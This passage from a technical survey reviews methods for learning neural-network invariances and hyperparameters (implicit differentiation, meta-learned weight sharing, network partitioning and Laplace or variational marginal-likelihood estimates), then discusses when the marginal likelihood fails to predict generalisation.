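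H has as many entries here as in the Laplace approximation. Lorraine and colleagues never store it, and approximate its inverse by a sum:

H⁻¹ ≈ α Σⱼ (I − αH)ʲ,

where α is a step size and the sum runs over a small number of terms. With α = 0.5, the first three terms in the example add up to 0.76, compared with the exact value of 0.8. Each term takes one product of H with a vector, so the memory needed does not grow with the number of terms. They prove that using a given number of terms is equivalent to differentiating through the same number of training steps around the optimum. The whole procedure costs a few times as much as ordinary training.

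In their augmentation experiment, a small network with 6,659 weights receives an image and random noise and produces an altered image. All the weights are hyperparameters, so the method isn't limited to a preset list of transformations such as rotations and shifts. With three terms in the sum, a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. Replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix gave 94.1%, which suggests that even a crude estimate of the indirect effect gives most of the benefit.

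Validation data can also be overfitted. Lorraine and colleagues gave every weight of an image network its own weight decay, more than 50 million hyperparameters, and used 50 training and 50 validation images. The network classified all 100 correctly but did much worse on test images. They also varied the share of data held out for logistic regression on MNIST. Holding out the usual 10% was enough for a single weight decay. With a separate weight decay for every weight, the best share was much larger, and retraining the model on all the data afterwards became essential.

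### Learning which weights to share from many tasks

Meta-learning uses held-out data from a whole family of tasks to find what they have in common. Zhou, Knowles and Finn (2020), in *Meta-Learning Symmetries by Reparameterization*, apply this to the structure of a layer. They write the layer's weight matrix W, unrolled row by row into a long vector, as

vec(W) = U v,

where v is a short list of filter values and U is a matrix that determines how the weights share them.

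For example, take a convolution with three inputs, two outputs and the filter (a, b). The outputs are ax₁ + bx₂ and ax₂ + bx₃, so the weight matrix has six entries and U has six rows and two columns:

| Weight | Row of U | Value |
|---|---|---|
| input 1 → output 1 | 1, 0 | a |
| input 2 → output 1 | 0, 1 | b |
| input 3 → output 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| input 1 → output 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| input 2 → output 2 | 1, 0 | a |
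| input 3 → output 2 | 0, 1 | b |

The layer remains a convolution for any a and b, because U fixes which weights are equal and which are zero. A different U gives a different symmetry. For example, with two inputs and two outputs, a U with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) gives the weights a, b, b, a, so swapping the inputs swaps the outputs. The entries of U need not be 0 or 1, so weights can also be partly shared. Zhou and colleagues prove that for every finite group, there is a U that makes the layer equivariant for all v.

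During training, an inner loop holds U fixed and adjusts v for each task by a gradient step on that task's training data. An outer loop then changes U to reduce the adjusted layer's loss on each task's held-out data, averaged over a batch of tasks. On a new task, only v is learned.

In the first experiment, each task was to imitate a one-dimensional layer with filters of width 3 after seeing one input and its output. The tasks had either exact or partial shift symmetry. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with MAML, which meta-learns good starting weights, and with a variant of their method that fits U to the tasks' training data without holding any out. The table gives the squared error on new tasks, for fewer and for more examples per training task.

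| Method | Exact symmetry, fewer examples | Exact symmetry, more examples | Partial symmetry, fewer | Partial symmetry, more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, fully connected | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| MAML, convolution | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Learned U, no held-out data | 3.2 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Learned U, held-out data | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

With exact symmetry, the learned weight matrix had the repeated diagonals of a convolution, without this structure being built in. With partial symmetry, the learned matrix outperformed the convolution. Held-out data mattered most when each task had few examples. With more examples, fitting U to the training data worked about as well as fitting it to held-out data, because a single U had to serve all the tasks and could not adapt to the quirks of any one.

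Zhou and colleagues then started from an ordinary convolution and generated tasks that were also symmetric under rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. The learned U reduced the error from 0.504 to 0.004. On real images they used few-shot classification, in which the network distinguishes new classes after seeing one or a few examples of each. They rotated, flipped and rescaled only the held-out images of each task, so the invariance had to come from U. With five classes of handwritten characters and one example of each, accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 87.3% for MAML and 94.6% for MAML with built-in rotation and mirror symmetry. With five classes of photographs and five examples of each, the accuracies were 65.2%, 61.5% and 56.8%, in the same order. In these image tests, people chose the transformations that defined the symmetry, and the method encoded that symmetry in the weights.

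The method has limits, most of which Zhou and colleagues state themselves. It works best when many tasks share a symmetry. It handles only finite groups, so it has to approximate continuous rotation with small steps, and smaller steps need more parameters. For a layer with 784 inputs, 784 outputs and 784 filter values, U would need 482 million entries, so they factor U into smaller matrices for large layers.

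*Equivariance Discovery by Learned Parameter-Sharing* (2022) uses a single dataset instead of many tasks. It fits the filter values to one part of the data and the sharing matrix to the other, then retrains the filter on all the data with the sharing fixed. An upper bound on the method's error suggests holding out more data than it trains on. This differs greatly from common practice but agrees with what Lorraine and colleagues found for large numbers of hyperparameters.

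### Scoring part of a network on data it has not seen

Mlodozeniec and colleagues wanted to keep the idea of the marginal likelihood without needing a determinant or a separate validation set. They start from the product form, in which the model predicts each piece of the data after learning from the earlier pieces. Doing this literally would take one trained network per piece, so they divide a single network instead.

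Suppose there are three chunks of data. The program also assigns each weight at random to one of three groups. The first group learns only from chunk 1, the second from chunks 1 and 2, and the third from all three. The program can then build smaller models by leaving some groups at their initial values:

| Weights in use | Data they have learned from | Chunk for scoring η |
|---|---|---|
| group 1 | chunk 1 | chunk 2 |
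| groups 1 and 2 | chunks 1 and 2 | chunk 3 |
| all groups | all chunks | none |

Gradient steps on η increase the sum of the two scores, and alternate with steps on the weights. In general the objective is

The sum Σₖ log p( chunk k | weights learned from chunks 1 to k − 1, η ), for k from 2 to the number of chunks, measures how well the weights learned from earlier chunks predict each new chunk, given η.

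This approximates the conditional marginal likelihood, because it leaves out the prediction of the first chunk from the prior. It also uses a single setting of the weights, whereas the exact formula averages over many. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that including the first chunk makes the objective a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, but this result relies on hard-to-check assumptions about how well the partial networks approximate the true posterior.

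On CIFAR-10 with the small ResNet from LILA's experiments, partitioning reached 86.1%, compared with 84.2% for LILA. On the fully rotated images it reached 79.1%, compared with 79.5%. The larger networks gave these results:

| Dataset and network | No learned invariance | Augerino | LILA | Partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 79.5% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| TinyImagenet, ResNet-50 | 44.2% | 41.1% | out of memory | 48.6% |
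| Rotated TinyImagenet, ResNet-50 | 31.5% | 44.5% | out of memory | 43.9% |

Augerino did worse than no learned invariance on the ordinary TinyImagenet images but best on the rotated ones, as expected when the reward for wide ranges is too strong. A later version of LILA solved its memory problem by using small groups of images. On TinyImagenet, this version gained 5.4 percentage points from learned invariances, compared with 4.4 for partitioning, but it had a higher starting point and a different training recipe.

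A step on η takes about as long as a step on the weights, which is the main practical advantage over LILA. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that, for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, one LILA update takes 18 times as long as a whole epoch of weight training.

They also compared partitioning with a plain validation split. Both methods learned the six invariance parameters of a ResNet-14 from 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. After choosing the parameters, the validation method could train for 20 more epochs on all the data.

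| Share held out (or in the second chunk) | Partitioning | Validation split | Validation split, then all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.0% | 78.9% | 81.3% |
| 30% | 83.7% | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% |

With the usual 10% of the data used for validation, the advantage of partitioning is less than a point, so a small validation set is evidently enough to tune six hyperparameters. But when 13 convolutional layers of a Wide ResNet were treated as hyperparameters, tuning them on 10% of the data gave 59.6% accuracy, while partitioning with three chunks gave 87.3%.

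Partitioning also has drawbacks. Some of the weights in the final network were trained on only part of the data. The user must also choose the chunk sizes, which change the accuracy by more than a point in the table. A poor choice can lower accuracy by more than the accuracy gap between partitioning and a validation split.

Partitioning is most attractive where a validation set is hard to obtain, as in federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stay on many users' devices. With 1,250 rotated digits spread over such devices, partitioning reached 85.7% accuracy, against 80.5% for ordinary federated training and 79.5% for Augerino. It also reduced the data the devices had to upload by 23%, because each device updates only some of the weights.

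### What each method needs

| Method | Held-out data | Tasks | Training runs | What a person still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | yes | one | about 15,000 small ones, then a final one | list of operations |
| Implicit differentiation | yes | one | one, plus retraining | size of the split |
| Meta-learned sharing | yes, in every task | many | one over all tasks, then a short one per new task | family of tasks, filter size |
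| Augerino | no | one | one | form and strength of the reward |
| Constrained optimisation | no | one | one | the symmetry |
| Partitioning | only from parts of the network | one | one | number and size of chunks |
| LILA | no | one | one | form of the prior, curvature approximation |

No experiment has compared all of these methods on the same network with equal tuning effort. Mlodozeniec and colleagues come closest, comparing Augerino, LILA and a validation split.

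The number of parameters to choose matters more than the method used to choose them. With a handful of invariance parameters and tens of thousands of images, holding out a validation split lowers accuracy by about a point, and the gradient of the validation loss is easy to compute because η enters the averaged network directly. LILA needs no validation data, which is a bigger advantage when examples are scarce or when every layer has its own setting.

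The methods also differ in how much they can discover. The constrained and projection methods of 2025 and 2026 need a named group and set how strictly each part of the network should obey it. Augerino and LILA choose ranges for a short list of transformations. Only the learned sharing matrix and the augmentation network of Lorraine and colleagues can represent a symmetry that nobody specified in advance, and they also need the most held-out data.

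## Which approximations are too crude to choose the right symmetry?

Every practical estimate of a deep network's marginal likelihood has some error. That error can lead to the wrong symmetry only if it changes with the invariance parameters η, because a constant error cancels when the program compares settings of η.

### Averaging over the last layer only

The estimate that needs the least computation averages over the weights of the last layer and treats all other weights as fixed. The earlier layers then turn each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer is a linear model of those features. In *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning*, Schwöbel, Ober and colleagues (2022) tested whether this estimate is enough to learn invariances. This was plausible because averaging a network's outputs over transformed copies of an image can make any network invariant,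 and the averaging happens after the last layer. They replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process, for which accurate estimates exist, and averaged its outputs in this way.

Training all the weights together with η failed. The Occam factor covered only the last layer, so the earlier layers could overfit without any penalty. These layers gave all training images of a class nearly the same features, whatever their orientation, so invariance did little to reduce the last layer's penalty. The earlier example of two images on one orbit shows why. The Jacobian with respect to the last layer's weights is the feature vector. If both images have the same feature vector of length 1, the Jacobians are parallel. The penalty is then 0.55, the same as for a network that averages over the orbit, so the invariant network has no advantage.

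Schwöbel and colleagues got around this by first training the network in the ordinary way. They then alternated between adjusting the Gaussian process and η with the network frozen, and adjusting the network. They used validation data to decide when to switch, so the method now needed held-out data.

The procedure worked on small problems. With 12,000 randomly rotated MNIST digits, accuracy was 94.3% for an ordinary convolutional network, 93.9% with a Gaussian process as the last layer, and 99.0% when that layer also learned its invariance. The learned range was 2.8 radians either way, close to the full 3.14. When the program learned the reciprocal of the range instead, the range came out at 2.7. With only 1,250 ordinary digits, the method nearly matched a network trained on all of MNIST. In detecting tumour tissue on lymph node scans, learning the rotation range raised accuracy from 80.2%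 to 81.7%.

On CIFAR-10, the method learned no useful invariance. A follow-up experiment investigated why, using ResNet-18 networks that were trained on images with small or larger random transformations and then frozen. Gaussian processes with different amounts of invariance were fitted to the networks' features. For a network that had seen almost no transformed images, accuracy peaked at 77.4% with almost no invariance and fell rapidly beyond that. For a network trained with moderate transformations, such as rotations of up to 18 degrees, the peak was 82.1%. When the network was trained with the same range of transformations as the Gaussian process used, accuracy did not drop steeply for larger transformations.

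More invariance helps only if the features have already adapted to it. Alternating training freezes the features while it adjusts the invariance parameters η, so a step towards more invariance looks harmful even when it would help once the features adapted. Joint training lets the features adapt, but it also lets them overfit. Schwöbel and colleagues conclude that a solution must also average over the weights of the earlier layers, as LILA later did with its Laplace estimate.

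### Ranking finished networks by their last layer

Van der Linden and colleagues tested model selection among already trained networks on QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules. They compared four versions of one architecture. The invariant and equivariant versions had rotation symmetry built into their layers, the augmented version had no such constraint but was trained on rotated molecules, and the plain version had neither the constraint nor the rotated training data. In each version, the last layer had 257 weights and the layers before it had 4.6 to 5.1 million in total.

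The equivariant network had the lowest test error on all five molecular properties, but the last-layer Laplace estimate ranked it first on only one, the dipole moment μ. The table compares μ with the orbital energy ε_HOMO, for which the estimate did not rank the equivariant network first. The log marginal likelihood is the training log likelihood minus the complexity penalty, up to rounding.

| Property | Network | Training error | Training log likelihood | Complexity penalty | Log marginal likelihood | Test error |
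|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | invariant | 0.0025 | −101,084 | 767 | −101,851 | 0.0204 |
| μ | equivariant | 0.0083 | −101,091 | 723 | −101,814 | 0.0145 |
| μ | augmented | 0.0048 | −101,086 | 799 | −101,886 | 0.0254 |
| μ | plain | 0.0038 | −101,086 | 798 | −101,884 | 0.0296 |
| ε_HOMO | invariant | 0.25 | −101,083 | 1,211 | −102,295 | 23.5 |
| ε_HOMO | equivariant | 2.97 | −101,084 | 1,243 | −102,327 | 21.4 |
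| ε_HOMO | augmented | 0.79 | −101,083 | 1,149 | −102,233 | 27.5 |
| ε_HOMO | plain | 0.23 | −101,083 | 1,148 | −102,231 | 33.7 |

On ε_HOMO and ε_LUMO, another orbital energy, the estimate ranks the four networks in exactly the wrong order by test error. van der Linden and colleagues call the marginal likelihoods indistinguishable because the training log likelihoods are nearly identical and far larger than the penalties. But the comparison depends only on the difference between the log marginal likelihoods. Taken literally, a gap of 96 means odds of e⁹⁶ to 1 in favour of the plain network, which has the higher test error.

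The likelihoods are probably so similar because the noise variance was apparently 1, which is so large compared with the training errors that they hardly affected the likelihood. With that variance and 110,000 training molecules, a perfect fit has a log likelihood of −55,000 × ln(2π) = −101,083, which is the value in the table. For both properties in the table, the ranking then depended almost entirely on the complexity penalty for 257 weights. Fitting the noise variance would probably not have helped, because the equivariant network had the highest training error on all five properties. For α, a property not in the table, the training errors were large enough to affect the likelihood, and the equivariant network ranked last because of its poorer fit, despite having the lowest complexity penalty.

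van der Linden and colleagues attribute the failure to the last-layer approximation, which they think is too insensitive to the geometric structure of the features. They expected a more flexible network to need a higher prior precision as protection against overfitting, but the best value was almost the same for all four. Their results on 3D shapes from ModelNet40 were mixed. When all the shapes were randomly rotated, the estimate correctly favoured the equivariant network. When the shapes shared one orientation, it slightly favoured the equivariant network although the plain one was more accurate. The width of prediction intervals, which they calibrated on held-out data, agreed with the test error in both experiments.

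### Ignoring how weights depend on each other

An estimate can cover every layer and still simplify the curvature matrix too much. KFAC keeps the dependence between weights in the same layer, whereas a diagonal approximation treats every weight separately. The crudest version, the diagonal empirical Fisher, squares the derivative of each training image's log likelihood with respect to a weight, then sums the squares over all images.

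Immer and colleagues compared four curvature approximations within LILA on 5,000 FashionMNIST images, each rotated by up to 90 degrees either way. With KFAC, LILA recovered the right range of rotations and had clearly better test accuracy than with the diagonal approximations. Replacing the GGN with the empirical Fisher made little difference with KFAC but a large difference with a diagonal matrix, and LILA learned the wrong invariances with the diagonal empirical Fisher. Immer and colleagues plot one random seed and report that the other two agreed.

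A network with two weights shows what a diagonal matrix loses. Suppose two images lie on one orbit, the prior precision and noise variance are both 1, and each Jacobian has length 1.

| Jacobians of the two images | Exact determinant | Diagonal determinant |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), parallel | 3 | 4 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), perpendicular | 4 | 4 |

The exact determinant is smaller for the invariant network, whose Jacobians are parallel. The diagonal approximation depends only on the squares of the Jacobian entries, so it ignores their signs and gives both networks the same penalty. It would be exact if the output for each image depended on only one weight, but in a real network the output usually depends on many.

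The empirical Fisher introduces another error because it replaces the curvature of the loss with squared derivatives. When a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the curvature with respect to the output score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, while the squared derivative is 0.01² = 0.0001, or 99 times smaller. Flexible networks fit most training images this confidently, so the empirical Fisher can greatly underestimate how strongly the data constrain the weights.

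The same diagonal empirical Fisher had reliably set the weight decay of ResNets in the 2021 experiments. Immer and colleagues suggest that learning invariances requires a better approximation than setting weight decay does. The two-weight example is consistent with this. Weight decay depends mostly on how large the curvature is compared with the prior, and the diagonal entries add up to the correct total curvature, which is 2 in both rows before adding the prior. Choosing an invariance, however, depends on whether different images constrain the same direction in weight space.

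### Lower bounds that are too loose

*Learning Invariant Weights in Neural Networks* (van der Ouderaa and van der Wilk, 2022) uses a variational lower bound instead of the Laplace formula, for networks with a single hidden layer. It transforms the first-layer filters instead of the images, which is mathematically equivalent apart from pixel interpolation. To keep the bound tight, the main test uses fixed random values for these filters and learns a posterior for the output weights only. This posterior includes the correlations between all the weights for the same class.

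They trained networks with fixed ranges of rotation on three versions of MNIST and compared the bound with test accuracy. Each cell gives the bound per image, then the accuracy.

| Rotation range | Digits at any angle | Digits rotated up to 90° | Original digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | −1.07, 79.3% | −0.80, 86.7% | −0.36, 96.0% |
| 45° | −0.63, 87.4% | −0.49, 91.1% | −0.26, 95.9% |
| 90° | −0.52, 90.3% | −0.44, 91.7% | −0.30, 94.7% |
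| 135° | −0.45, 91.2% | −0.45, 91.0% | −0.36, 92.1% |
| 175° | −0.43, 91.6% | −0.47, 90.5% | −0.45, 91.0% |
| learned | −0.43, 91.7% | −0.42, 92.3% | −0.26, 96.4% |

Among the fixed ranges, the one with the highest bound gave the most accurate network on both rotated versions, and on the original digits its network was within 0.1 percentage points of the best. Learning the range did at least as well as every fixed choice. The result mostly did not depend on the starting value, except that a network that started at 175 degrees on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees did not find the right range. Learning still worked when the first layer was trained as well, but the paper left open whether the bound would be tight enough for deeper networks.

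For deep networks, the usual approximation is mean-field, which treats all the weights as independent in the posterior. In the earlier example, 100 weights all multiply the same feature, with one training example and signal and noise variances of 1. The exact complexity penalty is ½ ln 101 = 2.31. The best mean-field bound has a penalty of 50 ln 2 = 34.66, so it lies 32 below the true log marginal likelihood. A diagonal curvature matrix gives the same penalty for linear models like this one. With 1,000 such weights, the gap grows to 343, although the extra weights add almost nothing to what the model can represent.

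The gap also depends on the hyperparameters. If the prior variance of each of the 100 weights is 0.01 instead of 1, the bound is only 0.15 too low, so maximising the bound favours a prior that is too narrow. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) shows this bias in a linear regression whose true prior standard deviation was 0.155. A posterior with all correlations recovered that value, but the mean-field posterior gave 0.092.

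In wide networks the bias can be extreme. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the best mean-field posterior returns to the prior as the width grows, so the network's predictions no longer depend on the data. The bound from such a posterior is of little use for choosing η. The invariances in the title are those of the weights, where many different settings give the same function. A mean-field posterior cannot represent all these equivalent settings, and the resulting gap in the bound disappears if the posterior equals the prior. *Central Limit Theorem for Bayesian Neural Network trained with Variational Inference* (2024) also reports the collapse as an established result for wide networks.

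### One peak out of many

KFAC and the full GGN both approximate the posterior around a single peak. Lotfi and colleagues use a model with one weight w to show how this can mislead. Each data point is Gaussian with mean sin(w) and variance 1, and the prior for w is uniform between −α and α. The posterior's peaks repeat because the sine does, so a wider prior covers more of them.

Suppose there is a single data point, at 0. The exact marginal likelihood is 0.316 whether α is π, 2π or 4π, because the number of peaks grows as fast as the width of the prior. The Laplace approximation includes only the peak at w = 0, so its estimate falls from 0.159 for α = π to 0.080 for 2π and 0.040 for 4π. Maximising it would shrink the prior even though the exact marginal likelihood stays the same. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the Laplace approximation can be a poor way to choose the prior scale of a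 neural network, where covering several different peaks improves the predictions.

Ignoring peaks matters less for a comparison if every setting has the same number of them. Swapping two hidden neurons gives an equivalent peak whatever η is, so leaving these peaks out does not affect the comparison. Other peaks exist only for some values of η. For example, if a fully connected network averages its outputs over four quarter turns, rotating all of its first-layer filters by 90 degrees leaves the function unchanged. Each peak has three extra copies that the network without averaging lacks, and ignoring them lowers the log estimate for the invariant network by ln 4, or about 1.4. This is tiny next to the differences Immer and colleagues measured. On fully rotated CIFAR-10, the log estimate for their half-width ResNet rose from −73,100 to −51,100 when it learned its invariances. Peaks that represent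 different functions could have a larger effect, but no experiment has measured how their number changes with η.

Lotfi and colleagues add that the curvature at the top of a peak may poorly describe even that one peak, for example if it is sharp at the top and wide further down. A variational bound is less local because it averages the fit over the whole approximate posterior, though it also usually covers only one peak.

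### Networks that are not at a minimum

The Laplace formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, including weight decay. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) shows that many modern networks have no such minimum because they use normalisation layers, such as batch normalisation. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by any positive number k leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but a smaller k always reduces the weight-decay penalty. The loss therefore keeps falling as k shrinks towards zero, without reaching a minimum. The k at which training ends depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size, so it contains no information about the data.

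The Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood can change when a network's weights are multiplied by k, even if its predictions stay the same. In such a network, the scaling divides the Jacobian by k and the curvature by k². For a direction with curvature 1 at k = 1 and a prior precision δ of 1, the complexity penalty ½ ln(1 + 1/k²) falls from 0.35 at k = 1 to 0.005 at k = 10.

Antorán and colleagues recommend a separate prior precision δ for each group of normalised weights. The penalty and the prior term both depend only on the product k²δ, so a δ that can adjust freely cancels k, but one shared with other layers can't. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) instead rescales the Jacobian of each weight so that k cancels.

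Stopping training early causes a related problem. Suppose a model has one weight θ, predicts θ, and is trained on a single target of 2 with noise variance 1. The exact marginal likelihood is highest at a prior precision of δ = 1/3, where the best weight is 1.5. If training stops with the weight at 2, where it fits the target perfectly, maximising the Laplace formula over δ at that weight gives 0.21. The prior is then too wide, and the model's error bars are too large.

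To fix this, Antorán and colleagues keep the trained network for making predictions and computing the Jacobians. They then find the best weights for the linearised network, a convex problem with a single solution, and use only those weights in the prior term of the formula. In the example this gives the exact answer, δ = 1/3. They tested the method on a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average negative log probability of the correct test label, so lower is better. Within each column, the predictions differ only in their uncertainty, because the underlying network is the same.

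| Weights in the formula | Prior precision | With batch normalisation | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| as trained | one for all layers | 0.570 | 0.412 |
| as trained | one per layer | 0.567 | 0.360 |
| best for the linearised network | one for all layers | 0.190 | 0.249 |
| best for the linearised network | one per layer | 0.194 | 0.193 |

Finding the right weights for the formula mattered more than using separate prior precisions, and it helped even without normalisation. Longer training did not help. In a smaller experiment, the predictions from the two versions of the formula moved further apart as training went on.

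LILA avoids the scaling problem because its networks have no normalisation layers, but it puts the current weights into the formula. The right-hand column suggests that this could distort its estimates. However, LILA keeps training the weights after each change to the prior, which Antorán and colleagues do not. They tuned only prior precisions, so the effect on a learned η remains unmeasured.

### Checks on an estimate

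The most direct check is to apply a known transformation to the training images and see whether the program recovers its range, as Immer and colleagues did with rotated, shifted and scaled images. The check should use the network and kind of data the user cares about, since the last-layer method passed on digits and failed on CIFAR-10. It also helps to test the opposite case, such as faces labelled with their angle of rotation, where the learned range should shrink to zero.

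Restarting from several values of η shows whether the result depends on the starting point, as it did for the network that started at 175 degrees. Learning 1/η instead of η should lead to the same model, as it very nearly did in the last-layer experiments on digits.

A user can check the curvature approximation by repeating the comparison on a small subset with a more accurate matrix. On a problem with 200 points, Immer and colleagues learned similar ranges of rotation with KFAC and the full GGN. For very small networks, annealed importance sampling can provide a reference value for the marginal likelihood. This method gradually moves random samples of the weights from the prior to the posterior, and a variant gives upper and lower bounds. Lotfi and colleagues note that such methods are hard to apply to large networks and usually provide no gradient for learning hyperparameters.

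Printing the fit term and the complexity penalty separately takes no extra training. For the two orbital energies in QM9, this would have shown that the fit terms were the same to within two units, and that 257 weights determined the ranking. Finally, a user who can spare some data can train three networks, with η at zero, at the learned value and at twice that value, and compare their errors on held-out images. This tests the learned invariance directly, regardless of what caused any error in the estimate.

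## Does a higher marginal likelihood mean better generalisation?

Even an exact marginal likelihood can favour the wrong model, because it measures how probable the training labels were before the model had learned anything. A practitioner usually wants to know how well the model will predict new data after training. Lotfi and colleagues base their critique on this difference. They accept the marginal likelihood for comparing fixed hypotheses, such as rival explanations of Mercury's orbit, where general relativity wins because it could have explained few other orbits. They object to using it to predict which trained model will generalise best.

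### Good predictions from an unlikely prior

The simplest case is estimating the mean of numbers with noise variance 1, using a Gaussian prior on the mean, centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. After 100 observations the data determine the mean almost completely, so σ = 10 and σ = 100 give nearly the same predictions. But the wider prior spreads its probability over ten times the range, so the marginal likelihood is ten times lower. In a version of this example, Lotfi and colleagues found that the predictions hardly changed once the prior variance exceeded 10, while the marginal likelihood kept falling.

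They also constructed a model with a narrow prior around a poor value. It had a higher marginal likelihood than a model with a wide prior, although it fitted the data worse. The model with the wide prior formed an accurate posterior from fewer points. Models that learn faster therefore do not always have higher marginal likelihoods, contrary to an idea that grew out of the connection Lyle drew between training speed and Bayesian model selection.

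This happens because the product form gives the first predictions as much weight as the last, although only the last resemble predictions on new data. Lotfi and colleagues drew 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model that included all nine with one that included only three. The larger model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller one. The larger model predicted the next point better from about 50 points onwards, but the marginal likelihood favoured the smaller model until there were 297 points.

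Part of the problem was the prior, which gave all nine frequencies the same expected amplitude even though the true amplitudes shrank with frequency. With a prior that matched this pattern, the nine-frequency model did well on both counts. In practice, however, people use model selection when they do not know which prior is right.

The marginal likelihood also does not measure the benefit of averaging predictions that disagree on new inputs. Its logarithm equals the average fit of single weight settings drawn from the posterior, minus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. Bayesian predictions instead average the outputs of many weight settings. If the posterior has several peaks that fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs, this average can be much more accurate than any single setting.

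### Overfitting with a flexible prior

The marginal likelihood can also overstate how well a model will generalise. Lotfi and colleagues drew 100 evenly spaced points from a Gaussian process and trained two models on the first 50. The first was an ordinary Gaussian process. The second used a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units as its prior mean, and the network's weights were trained by gradient steps on the marginal likelihood. The second model fitted the first 50 points closely but made wrong and very confident predictions for the other 50.

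The formula for a Gaussian process explains this. If μ is the vector of prior means at the training inputs, then

log p(y) = −½ (y − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(y − μ) − ½ log|C| − (n/2) log 2π.

The mean μ appears only in the fit term. A network with about 2,700 weights can make μ almost equal to the 50 targets, and the complexity term ½ log|C| doesn't penalise this. The result resembles MacKay's Sure Thing hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data that occurred.

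### Negative correlations among architectures

To test the marginal likelihood on neural networks, Lotfi and colleagues repeated the architecture comparison of Immer and colleagues from 2021, which had found rank correlations of 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained 25 convolutional networks and ResNets of different depths and widths, and used the Laplace approximation with KFAC. The outcome depended on the prior precision:

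| Prior precision | Correlation of the estimate with test accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| fixed at 100 | positive |
| fixed at 0.1 or 0.001 | increasingly negative as the precision falls |
| one value for all layers, learned | positive overall, negative among the convolutional networks alone |
| one value per layer, learned | positive, and stronger than with a single value |

Changing the fixed precision had little effect on the test accuracies. The ranking reversed because a weak prior penalises a large network more than a small one. The Laplace estimate sums this penalty over all the network's weights.

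The last row is the setting that Immer and colleagues used, so the two results are compatible. Lotfi and colleagues object that the theory gives no particular reason to use one precision per layer. They expect the correlation to break down with too few hyperparameters, such as one precision for the whole network, or too many, such as a separate prior mean and variance for each weight.

They also trained six architectures, from LeNet with 62,006 weights to VGG19 with 20 million, on 250 to 45,000 images from CIFAR-10. The marginal likelihood estimate correlated positively with the test log likelihood for small training sets and negatively for larger ones. This experiment used a diagonal curvature matrix, which was too crude for LILA, so it is weaker evidence about the exact marginal likelihood. But the problem also appears in the sine and cosine example, where the calculation is exact, so the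 approximation is not the only cause.

### Starting the score later

The obvious repair is to drop the early predictions. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, had already shown what the full score contains. They proved that

log p(y) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n),

where S(p) is a cross-validation score. It is the average log probability of a held-out point when the model has learned from the other n − p points, taken over all ways of holding out p points. In the earlier example with the targets (1, 1), the invariant model has S(2) = −1.42, for predicting from the prior alone, and S(1) = −0.11, for predicting one target from the other. They add up to its log marginal likelihood of −1.53. About a tenth of the terms in the sum come from models that have learned from less than 5% of the data on average.

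Fong and Holmes therefore recommend using 10% or 50% of the data for preparation and scoring only the rest. They tested this by choosing between a constant, a line and a quadratic curve for 100 noisy points from a straight line. They tried prior variances of 0.1, 1 and 10,000 for the coefficients other than the intercept. The table leaves out 0.1, which led to the same choices as 1. The last two columns give the score after preparation on half of the data, scaled up to 100 points.

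| Model | Log marginal likelihood, variance 1 | Log marginal likelihood, variance 10,000 | Prepared score, variance 1 | Prepared score, variance 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.82 | −158.82 | −153.21 | −153.21 |
| Line (correct) | −156.26 | −160.81 | −149.66 | −149.68 |
| Quadratic | −157.80 | −166.93 | −150.04 | −150.08 |

With the vague prior, the marginal likelihood selects the constant. The prepared score selects the line under all three priors and hardly changes from one prior to another.

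Lotfi and colleagues call essentially the same quantity the conditional marginal likelihood:

log p(y_m, …, y_n | y₁, …, y_{m−1}) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), for i from m to n.

With the cut-off m = 1, the formula gives the full marginal likelihood, and with m = n, averaged over all orders of the data, it gives leave-one-out cross-validation. For any m above 1, the result depends on the order, but one random order may be enough when both parts of the data are large. Lotfi and colleagues generally found large values of m best. In the sine and cosine example they set m to 85 of 100 points, and the nine-frequency model then scored 28.9 against 11.45.

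They trained each of the 25 architectures on 80% of the data and fitted a Laplace approximation to the same 80%. They used another 5% to rescale the approximate posterior, which they had to shrink by factors between 10 and 1,000, and computed the score on the last 15%. This score correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior precision they tried. The exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident. Correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

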